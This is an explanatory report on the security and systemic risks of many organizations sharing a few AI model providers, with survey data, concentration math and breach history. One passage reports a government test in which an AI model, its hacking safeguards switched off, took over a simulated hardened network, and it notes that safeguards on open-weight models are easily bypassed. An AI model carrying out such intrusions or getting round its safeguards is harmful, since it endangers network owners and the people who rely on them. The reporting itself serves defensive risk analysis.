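# The security risks of many organizations relying on a few AI model providers

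## How organizations' work reaches a few model providers

A model provider is a company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own or rented servers and sells access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their customers include banks, hospitals, law firms, software companies and government departments. Much of the material these customers send is sensitive, including loan files, patient letters, draft contracts and source code. Most organizations could not afford to train a leading model, so they pay a provider for access to one.

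Concentration risk is the danger created when many organizations depend on the same few suppliers. It is older than AI, since banks have long shared payment networks and companies of every kind share cloud computing services. Security specialists worry about a single point of compromise, meaning one system, key or person through which an attacker could reach many organizations. Such a compromise would cause a correlated loss, which is harm to many organizations from a single cause. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) lists advances in AI among the developments that tie financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

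An organization may reduce its overall risk by moving its work to a large provider that many others also use. Such a provider can pay for security staff that a regional hospital, for example, cannot afford. Whether the move makes the organization safer depends on what customers hand over, what the provider keeps, and how many organizations use the same provider.

### One request, from the analyst's desk and back

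Suppose an analyst at a mid-sized bank asks an AI agent to review a haulage company's loan application. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as reading email or changing code, with permissions its user has granted. The analyst types two sentences asking the agent to check the application against the bank's lending policy and draft a note for the credit committee.

The request that leaves the bank is much longer than two sentences. The agent's software adds standing instructions, a list of the tools the agent may use, and the text of the documents: the company's accounts, its bank statements, the directors' identity papers, and perhaps the lending policy. The request also includes a secret key that identifies the bank's account. Anyone who obtains that key can send requests in the bank's name.

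Many large firms route such requests through a gateway, a program that collects traffic from all their AI applications, checks who is making each request, removes some data, such as account numbers, and chooses which model to use. A bank can run its own gateway or buy one as a service. If it buys the service, one more company handles the readable text. The gateway then sends the request either directly to the model provider or to a cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that sells access to models alongside its other computing services.

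Encryption protects a request in transit, but the servers that run the model normally decrypt it because they need readable text to compute an answer. They split the text into fragments, convert each fragment into numbers, and use the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) to produce the answer one fragment at a time. Automatic filters may scan the request and the answer for signs of misuse. The provider's systems also store logs of what customers sent to a model, what it returned and what it did. How long the provider keeps these logs depends on the product and the contract.

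With an agent, the first output is often an instruction to use a tool. The instruction might be to fetch the haulage company's repayment history from the bank's loan database. A connector, a link that gives a model or another program access to a customer's files, email or databases, then fetches the history with a credential the bank issued. The software sends the result back to the model, usually along with everything that came before, and the cycle repeats, possibly dozens of times for one loan file. The provider therefore receives whatever the agent looked up as well as what the analyst attached. At the end, the agent saves its draft in the bank's document system and emails the committee's secretary.

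A connector's security depends heavily on where its credential is stored. If the bank runs the connector on its own machines, the credential stays there, and the model can only send requests, which the bank's software can refuse. If the provider hosts the connector, the provider stores a token that gives access to part of the bank's systems, and a thief who steals the token can use it without going through the model. Even when the bank keeps the credential, someone who controls the model's output controls what the agent requests, and the only remaining barriers are the bank's own permission checks and the employee who has to approve the action.

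### What a provider holds

A model provider that processes the loan file has four assets worth attacking. It holds the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring. It holds logs from many customers in one place. It has some access to customers' systems, through stored tokens or through agents that customers let in. It also controls the channel for updating models. When engineers change the model, its standing instructions or its filters on the provider's servers, the customer's next request uses the new version without the customer installing anything.

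The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a working group's concern that firms can see little of how the models they use are designed, how their performance changes and when they will be updated, which makes it harder for firms to assess risk and keep control. The consortium's members come from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities, and they speak for themselves, not for the Bank.

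Security specialists classify harms by which of three goals they undermine: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters systems or data without authority, and availability means that services keep working. Each of the four assets matters to all three goals, but not equally.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
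|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model and search it for weaknesses | An altered model can give altered answers to every customer who uses it | If the servers that run the weights stop, customers' requests fail |
| Logs | One break-in can expose many customers' prompts, files and answers | An intruder who edits the records can hide what an agent did | Losing them hampers investigations, while ordinary service continues |
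| Access to customers' systems | A stolen token opens files or mailboxes | An intruder can send, change or delete things as if they were the agent | Cancelling tokens in an emergency stops the agents that need them |
| Update channel | A changed setting can send data to the wrong place | One bad update reaches everyone on that version | Withdrawing a version breaks software written for it |

Theft of the weights may be the worst of these for the provider's business, but not for the bank. The weights contain no loan files unless the provider trained the model on them, so a thief who copies only the weights learns nothing about the haulage company. A thief who copies the logs learns a great deal about the company but doesn't get the model. If an intruder altered the weights instead of copying them, every customer of that model would be relying on answers the intruder had shaped.

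### Dependence the contracts do not show

The bank in the example knows that it uses a model provider, because its analyst's agent runs on one. It may not know about the other providers it relies on. Suppose it also buys a contract-review tool, a call-center assistant and a coding assistant, each from a different vendor. If all three vendors send their text to the same model, the products share a weak point, even though the purchasing department lists three separate suppliers. This is indirect dependence, which means relying on a provider through another supplier whose product is built on it. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes the same pattern among British financial companies, whose exposure can extend beyond their direct suppliers when different software companies use the same models or cloud services. A vendor can also change models without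 renaming its product, so a bank's record of its dependence from last year may be out of date.

The layers between an organization and a model fail separately, so it helps to consider each one on its own. A law firm that divides its work between two developers' models, and reaches both through the same cloud company, is protected against a defect in either model but not against an outage at the cloud company. A second firm that reaches one model through two clouds can keep working if one cloud goes down, but a bad update to the model would affect it on both routes. If either firm sends everything through one gateway, its arrangement does not protect it against a stolen gateway password.

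The four assets are also divided among the layers. When a cloud company runs another developer's model on its own servers, the cloud company is the model provider in the sense used here. The logs may stay with the cloud company, but the weights and updates still come from the developer. An intruder at the developer might then be able to tamper with the model that processes the law firm's documents without being able to read the documents.

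The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) summarize a June discussion of how easily customers could switch providers. The consortium's working group on concentration said that concentration stems from the way companies supply AI, particularly models and computing power, where alternatives are limited. Someone at the meeting asked whether ready-made online software deepens the dependence compared with models that a firm hosts itself, since such software may be harder to replace. The working group replied that it had considered this and that its survey pointed to greater reliance on ready-made software. The survey went to the members' own professional contacts, so it offers informed opinion from people who buy and run these systems but is a weak basis for any percentage.

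### A number for concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H, the sum of the squared market shares. If supplier *i* has share *s*ᵢ, then

H = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A single supplier gives H = 1, and very many small ones give a value near 0. Take four suppliers with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market:

H = 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

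Competition authorities usually square each firm's percentage share and add the results. For shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, this gives 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 points, out of a maximum of 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated.

Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, which is useful for security purposes because it makes H the probability that two customers picked at random (with replacement) have the same supplier. This holds if each customer uses only one supplier and the shares are shares of customers. In the example, the probability is three in ten. The inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, here about 3.3.

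The index measures concentration only in the market for which it is calculated. If three vendors of legal software each have a third of the customers, H for legal software is 0.33. If all three build on the same model, H for the underlying models is 1, but a survey of law firms' software suppliers will miss this. The index also doesn't measure how well defended the top supplier is.

### What UK financial firms reported in 2026

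British finance offers unusually detailed evidence because its regulators have repeatedly surveyed firms about AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, ran the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and published it on October 26. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment companies, and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of the respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators cautioned that changes in who answered and what the survey covered limit comparisons between years.

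Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among systems that firms rated highly material, meaning roughly that it would matter a lot if they went wrong, the figure was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous edition, defined materiality as a rating of impact that could include the number of customers affected, the sums involved, the system's importance to business decisions and the possible effect on the firm's solvency.

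Outside suppliers' share of highly material systems rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026, but the category itself became a smaller part of all reported systems. According to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. Multiplying the shares shows that highly material systems from outside suppliers fell from about 5.6% to 3.7% of all reported systems, while those built in-house fell from about 10% to 3%. The outside share of the category grew largely because of this sharper fall in in-house systems. The number of highly material systems from outside suppliers still grew by at least half, since the category grew and their share of it rose. Part of that growth may reflect a larger sample than the 118 firms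 that answered in 2024. A few companies also weigh heavily in the totals, as ten firms account for 43% of all reported systems.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of systems they had developed internally, while only 24% claimed it of systems from outside. For outside systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. These figures are self-reported, and the 77% may be too high. Still, the gap is consistent with the loan file example, in which most of the file's path runs through machines the bank cannot inspect.

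DIGIT also reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions, 46% had agents that carried out actions within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within the next year. The bank's imaginary loan agent, which reads widely and writes a draft, is therefore fairly typical. These limits protect integrity more than confidentiality, because an agent that can only read can still expose everything it reads.

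The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Even if those three had equal shares, they alone would put H at about 0.21, or 2,080 points. This figure measures concentration in the cloud layer, not which models run there.

The Bank of England published a comparable figure for models in 2024. The top three providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The corresponding figure for cloud was 73%. The regulators had asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of each kind, so a supplier that ran one small experiment counted as much as one that handled half a bank's paperwork. The question also covered all types of AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI sell, made up only 17% of uses at the time, and many of the named suppliers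 probably sold narrower products. DIGIT reports that by 2026 generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the reported systems. The 44% figure is therefore likely a poor guide to today's market for general-purpose models, and probably too low.

"Third party" also includes any outside supplier, however small, so 39% is too high as a measure of dependence on the big model providers. But a bank that writes its own application around a rented model might well describe the result as built in-house, which would make the figure too low. Wraight reports that 40% of firms rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

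### How large are the biggest model providers?

Nobody publishes an audited table of market shares for AI models, and several of the most quoted estimates come from investors. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated each provider's share of companies' AI use in production, not their spending. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports that Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies and startups that build AI applications, and that it has invested substantially in Anthropic, which ranked first. The figures cover larger US companies and financially successful AI startups and exclude consumer products, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*.

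*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, ranks OpenAI first in spending by a wide margin. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, the firm surveyed 100 chief information officers at Forbes Global 2000 companies and also asked them what shares they expected in 2026.

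Two further estimates cover finance, and neither comes from a venture capital firm. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) counts the organizations that use each provider at all. It draws on 628 financial institutions, technology vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, according to *FinTech firms lead as AI becomes mainstream in finance* (Prabhudesai, 2026). Evident, which benchmarks banks' use of AI, counts the uses that 50 large banks have announced. Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature* reports the result. Evident calculates OpenAI's share only from the announcements that disclosed a vendor (Sandle, 2026). Banks choose what to announce, so uses they consider sensitive may be missing.

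| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Share of AI use in production | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Share of spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |
| a16z, reported by EMARKETER | Expected for 2026 | Market share | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Published 2026 | Share of financial firms using each provider | OpenAI 76%, Google 57%, Anthropic 35%, DeepSeek 15% |
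| Evident, reported by Computer Weekly | End of 2025 | Share of announced uses at 50 large banks | OpenAI about a third, down from half |

The investors disagree about who leads, but their different samples and measures could explain that without bias on either side. For example, a company may send most of its requests to a cheap model but spend most of its money on an expensive one. Their figures for concentration are closer. Menlo's shares give an H of between 0.21 and 0.23, depending on how many companies make up the unnamed 13%, and the shares that a16z's respondents expected for 2026 give about 0.35. Both are above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The top three have 77% in Menlo's estimate and 89% in the a16z projection. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier source's figure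 of over 80% of deployments for the top three and warn that losses could be correlated as a result.

The Cambridge percentages cannot be used in the index because they add up to far more than 100, as many firms use several providers. The same is true of a panel of about 1,000 companies, compiled by the data firm Yipit and cited by a16z, in which about 85% used OpenAI and about 55% Anthropic. Using two providers can reduce the impact of an outage if the customer is able to switch between them. It can also weaken confidentiality, because if a firm sends the same loan files to both, a thief could steal them from either one.

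Some of these numbers will be out of date. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, so the market could easily have a different leader by December 2026. Meta's 9% is also a separate case, because Meta released the weights of its Llama models and companies can download and run them on servers of their own choosing. A break-in at Meta would not expose those companies' logs.

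Cloud shares are counted separately from model shares, because adding them together would count the same work twice. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 46% of financial firms used Amazon's cloud, and the top three cloud companies together served more than 80%. The 46% includes every firm that rents Amazon's computers, regardless of which AI model it runs there, or whether it runs one. Google appears in both counts because it develops models and also hosts other companies' models, so a bank that uses a Google model in Google's cloud relies on one company for both. Among the regulators surveyed, 48% used OpenAI's models.

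## Why sharing a provider makes rare losses larger

When many organizations share a provider, the average yearly loss can stay the same while the worst years become far worse. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) lets analysts calculate how much worse.

Suppose N firms each use one model provider, and each firm loses an amount L if an attacker compromises that provider. In any year an attacker compromises a given provider with probability p, and a break-in at one provider makes a break-in at another neither more nor less likely. If provider *i* serves a share *s*ᵢ of the firms, a break-in there costs NL*s*ᵢ. The expected yearly loss is

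E = p × NL × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …) = NLp

The shares add up to 1, so the average does not depend on how the firms are divided among providers.

The standard deviation, which measures how far yearly losses typically stray from their average, does depend on it. A loss of size A that occurs with probability p has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of A²p(1 − p). The variances of independent losses add up, so

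Variance = (NL)² × p(1 − p) × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …) = (NL)² × p(1 − p) × H

Standard deviation = NL × √(p(1 − p)H)

If every firm runs its own system, each firm is in effect its own provider and H is 1/N. The table uses 1,000 firms and a loss of 1 unit per firm, where a unit could be $1 million.

| Arrangement | p | Expected loss | Standard deviation | What happens in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
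| Every firm on its own | 2% | 20 | 4.4 | Almost always, attackers hit between 7 and 35 firms |
| Three equal providers | 2% | 20 | 81 | No loss in 94% of years, a third of the firms hit in almost 6% |
| One provider | 2% | 20 | 140 | No loss in 98% of years, every firm hit in 2% |
| One provider, ten times safer | 0.2% | 2 | 45 | No loss in 99.8% of years, every firm hit in 0.2% |

The safer provider cuts the expected loss from 20 to 2, but the standard deviation is about ten times what it was when each firm used a separate system. When p is small, the standard deviation depends almost entirely on p multiplied by H. Moving from 1,000 separate systems to one provider multiplies H by 1,000, so the provider would have to be about 1,000 times safer to keep the standard deviation at 4.4. Moving from three equal providers to one would require the remaining provider to be only about three times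 safer to keep the standard deviation unchanged.

Moving to the safer provider cuts a single firm's chance of a loss from 2% to 0.2%, so the firm has little reason to care about the standard deviation of the total loss. The standard deviation matters to whoever bears that total, such as an insurer, a financial regulator, or a region whose hospitals all lose the same service on the same day.

### What the formula leaves out

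An intruder may not reach every customer. Suppose a break-in at the single provider exposes exactly one customer in ten. With p at 2%, the expected loss is 2, the same as if break-ins were a tenth as likely but exposed every customer. The standard deviation is 14 in the first case and 45 in the second. Limiting how far an intruder can get therefore reduces losses in the worst years more than preventing nine break-ins out of ten, even though the average loss is the same.

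Firms also differ in size, so the shares in H should be shares of the money at risk. Measuring them this way makes separate systems look less safe. If one large bank accounts for a tenth of that money and the other 999 firms split the rest equally, the standard deviation is about 15 even with no shared provider.

The loss per firm may also grow with the number of victims. A thousand firms that need investigators, lawyers and replacement software in the same week compete for a limited supply, and firms that trade with one another pass on their losses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists collective harm greater than the sum of individual harms as one mark of systemic risk. If a mass break-in tripled the loss per firm, the single provider with p at 2% would cost 60 in an average year instead of 20, so concentration would raise the average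 too. The ten-times-safer provider would have an expected loss of 6, well below 20, but a standard deviation of 134.

### The case for one well-defended provider

A large provider can employ security specialists around the clock. When its engineers fix a flaw in its servers, every customer gets the fix at once. A thousand firms running their own servers would each have to notice the fix, test it and install it, and some would take months.

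Patching quickly matters more now that AI finds software flaws in bulk. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Every organization that runs the software on its own systems has to install each of these fixes too.

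Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that organizations that failed to do the basics had the least room for error (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). This favors centralization if the large provider does the basics reliably, since a hospital with two IT staff may not.

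Defenders also have AI, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that they could not yet use it as freely as attackers, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). This may be because an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, while a defender's agent could take down the systems it is supposed to protect. A large provider can better afford to build and test automated defenses that avoid such accidents.

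It is hard to say how much safer all this makes a provider. The factor of ten in the table is an assumption, and the true factor could be larger or smaller. It could also change as the provider gains customers, because attackers may put more effort into a target that more organizations rely on.

### What attackers stand to gain, and what they pay

An attack is worthwhile for a profit-seeking attacker if

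q × G > C

where q is the chance of success, G the gain from success and C the cost of trying. Say one firm's files are worth 1 to the attacker, and a given amount of effort has a 20% chance of getting them. The expected gain is 0.2. A provider holds the files of 1,000 such firms, and the same effort has only a 2% chance of success there because the defenses are ten times better. The expected gain is 20. An attacker could therefore justify spending a hundred times as much on the provider, and some of that money would go toward raising the chance of success.

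The provider's advantage thus depends on who is attacking. A provider might stop 99 of every 100 attackers who target an ordinary law firm and still face foreign intelligence services that would never target the firm. If these additional attackers raised p from 0.2% back to 2%, the benefit in the table's last row would disappear. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which the average loss per user in the worst years rises with the number of users when the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number and the cost of the attack does not.

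In practice, the value of a breach to an attacker probably grows more slowly than the number of customers exposed. A thief who steals a thousand firms' files cannot read, sell or exploit all of them equally well, and a spy may want only one customer's secrets.

Small organizations have long had some protection because they are poor targets, but cheap automated attacks take it away. Suppose an attack costs 0.5. It isn't worth launching against the single firm, where the expected gain is 0.2, but is well worth launching against the provider. If the cost drops to 0.01, the single firm becomes a target too. Cheaper attacks therefore strengthen the case for small organizations to move their work to a provider with better defenses.

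In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results showing how cheaply an AI model can take over a simulated company network. The network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model use, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

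The model started on a machine with access to the network but no login for it. The institute gave it only one objective, to recover a scrambled copy of the password of the research division's main administrator. The model tested hypotheses about how the network's services worked and built or repaired its own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's help with hacking. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. A misconfigured router let the model pose as a machine inside the network and reach protected services directly, which the designers had not intended. Zorz adds that a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation,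 and that the software lacked the newest patches. However, the model had no internet access, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute regards the results as a minimum.

The $168 therefore covers only the model's work in a small, unguarded network. A real attacker would also have to get inside, avoid discovery and do something useful with the access. A model provider's systems are larger, have more ways in and rely heavily on cloud services, which the test network lacked. The provider also has staff who investigate alarms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests how much the target's difficulty matters. In its tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite.

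The missing safeguards may be the least reassuring of the conditions, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and its safeguards are easy to bypass. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that such models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. With the same lag, attackers would have an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. However, the institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

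### When providers fail together

The formula treats providers as independent, but they may rent servers from the same cloud company, run the same software, or buy from the same contractors. If the failures of any two providers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes

NL × √(p(1 − p) × [H + ρ(1 − H)])

When ρ is 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. When ρ is 1, the providers always fail together, so H drops out of the formula and the risk is the same however many providers there are.

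The three equal providers in the earlier example each have a 2% yearly chance of compromise. Suppose all three run on one cloud, and a break-in at the cloud company, with a yearly chance of 0.5%, compromises all of them. That 0.5% is part of each provider's 2%. The correlation between the providers is then about 0.25, and the standard deviation rises from 81 to 99. The chance of losing all three in one year rises much more, from 1 in 125,000 to about 1 in 200. A customer comparing the providers' individual security records would not see this increase, because each provider's own risk is still 2%.

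Separate systems that run the same software can also fail together. In the 2003 paper *CyberInsecurity*, the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows, one flaw could expose most of them at once, no matter how many organizations owned them. The paper compared this to a monoculture in farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop.

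Geer's argument complicates the case against shared AI providers, because firms without one may still share other software. The 1,000 firms that stood alone in the table had a standard deviation of 4.4 only because their break-ins were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard deviation is about 45, the same as for the single provider that is ten times safer, and the provider still has a tenth of the expected loss. A correlation of 0.1 means that once attackers have broken into one firm, the chance that they break into any other given firm in the same year is about 12% instead of 2%. That seems plausible for firms that run the same operating system and email software. A shared provider adds to concentration risk most clearly when it replaces systems that differed from firm to firm.

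In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan extended the idea from software flaws to decisions by studying firms that use an algorithm to rank job applicants. They showed that firms that all adopt the same algorithm can make worse hires on average, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm would otherwise have used. This can happen without any attack or malfunction, because the firms lose the benefit of judging applicants independently.

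Using different companies' models should restore some of that independence, if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. For every pair of models, the study measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

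On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and designs, which makes two of the best models less useful as checks on each other. One pair, from Google and the AI company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

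Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to any reader. The study also covers models that newer ones have since replaced. It is not direct evidence about break-ins, because two models can make the same mistakes while their owners keep customers' logs in separate systems. The results bear mainly on integrity. If forged accounts lead one model to approve a loan, a second provider's model may well approve it too. Kim and colleagues also found that a model asked to grade less accurate models overrated them, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.

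The researchers then simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so shared error accounts for only part of the gap.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the synchronized failure of several similar ones. H captures only the first danger, so the correlation ρ has to represent the second. For leaked files, ρ depends on the clouds, software and staff that providers share, while for bad answers it depends on how similar their models are. The same two providers could therefore have a ρ near 0 for one kind of failure and near 1 for the other.

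### The systemic floor

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, study what happens when the number of users grows very large. They use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst years. At the 99% level, those are the worst 1% of years.

In their model each AI agent's loss has two parts. One comes from causes specific to that agent and averages μ. The other is a shock of size M that strikes all agents together with probability p, for example because they share a model. As the number of agents grows, the specific losses average out, and the expected shortfall per agent approaches

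M × p ÷ (1 − τ) + μ

where τ is the chosen level, such as 0.99, and p is no larger than 1 − τ. This limit is the systemic floor. It doesn't contain the number of agents, so adding more of them cannot push the worst years below it.

The table's last row gives an example. With M at 1, p at 0.2%, τ at 0.99 and no other losses, the floor is 0.2 per firm, or 200 for the 1,000 firms. If every firm stands alone with p at 2%, the same measure is about 33. Sharing the safer provider therefore cuts the expected loss to a tenth but makes losses in the worst 1% of years about six times larger. With a million firms, the measure would be close to the ordinary average of 2% of firms if they stood alone, but would stay at 20% if they shared the provider.

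Interaction between agents can raise the floor. If each agent passes on half of the average harm it observes in the others, the floor doubles. Agents that defer to one another more in a crisis can create a common shock even if they don't share a model. Compromises can also spread from agent to agent. The outbreak stays small if each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, but if each infects two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of all agents. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups would limit it to about 20%, unless the attacker starts in several groups at once.

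Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that only prevention or less sharing can. For irreversible harm, this follows from their model's assumption that detection comes only after the damage. The assumption fits a thief who copies a bank's loan files in one night, but it fits less well if an intruder spends weeks moving from customer to customer, because an early alarm would then protect many of them. Nagaraj and Lee also state that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet estimated them from real deployments, so the paper does not show how high the floor is for today's providers.

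They add that firms acting on their own will spend too little on prevention, because each one ignores the harm that its weakness causes to others. This shortfall grows with the number of organizations a firm's weakness can harm, and a model provider with thousands of customers can harm more organizations than almost any of those customers can.

### Why insurers find these losses hard to price

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because the yearly total for a large pool is then predictable. Suppose an insurer covers all 1,000 firms and p is 2%. It needs capital to cover the gap between expected losses and those of a very bad year, and its investors want an 8% annual return on that capital. If the firms' losses are independent, capital of 20 is ample and premiums must total about 22. If the firms share one provider, the insurer needs capital of 980 and premiums must total about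 98. Making the provider ten times safer cuts expected losses by 90%, but premiums fall only to about 82. Real insurers can use the same capital to back unrelated risks such as storms, so the actual difference would be smaller.

The insurer also has to estimate p, the annual chance of a break-in. Over ten years, 1,000 separate firms would have about 200 break-ins if p were 2% and about 20 if it were 0.2%, so the insurer could easily tell which was right. One shared provider would probably have no break-ins over ten years in either case, with a chance of 82% if p were 2% and 98% if it were 0.2%. A provider's clean record is therefore weak evidence, for insurers and customers alike, that its risk is 0.2% rather than 2%.

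*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies mostly on what insurers say publicly, which may differ from what they would pay on a claim. Insurers already offer cover for some AI errors, including false statements by a model and declining performance. The paper identifies dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI, because a failure at one could lead many policyholders to claim at once. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

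Many insurers may already carry this risk without charging for it. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers or for a company that specializes in insuring AI, say that most of the exposure is in existing cyber and liability policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. They argue that past claims are a poor guide to future ones because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They advise insurers to cover AI explicitly but, for now, to exclude losses from failures at model providers. A bank with such a policy could be insured against its own agent's mistakes but not against a break-in at its provider.

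For the most extreme losses, Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government support. They warn that about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. They cite the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when the loss of terrorism insurance held up construction projects and grounded aircraft.

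## What breaches at shared software and cloud suppliers have shown

The loss formula assumes that a break-in at a provider harms every customer. In real breaches at shared suppliers, the proportion harmed has ranged from well under 1% to nearly all. Five cases between 2020 and 2024 are documented well enough to explain the difference. None of the suppliers was an AI company, but the attackers used a tampered update, a stolen signing key, a software flaw and stolen passwords, all of which a model provider also has to guard against.

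### SolarWinds (2020)

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the company and hid malicious code in Orion's updates, so customers who installed a routine update also let the attackers in. SolarWinds sent out the tainted versions between March and June 2020, according to SecurityWeek. The US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* recounts that the security firm FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November and later told SolarWinds that Orion had been compromised. When the news broke in December, the spying had gone unnoticed for almost nine months, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters.

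SolarWinds had about 300,000 customers and notified roughly 33,000 that used Orion, SecurityWeek reported. Up to 18,000 downloaded a tainted version. That is the most quoted number from the case, but it is easy to misread because not every download gave the attackers a way in. Some of these customers never installed the tainted version, SolarWinds said in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. Others ran it on isolated networks, where the code could not contact the attackers' server, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*.

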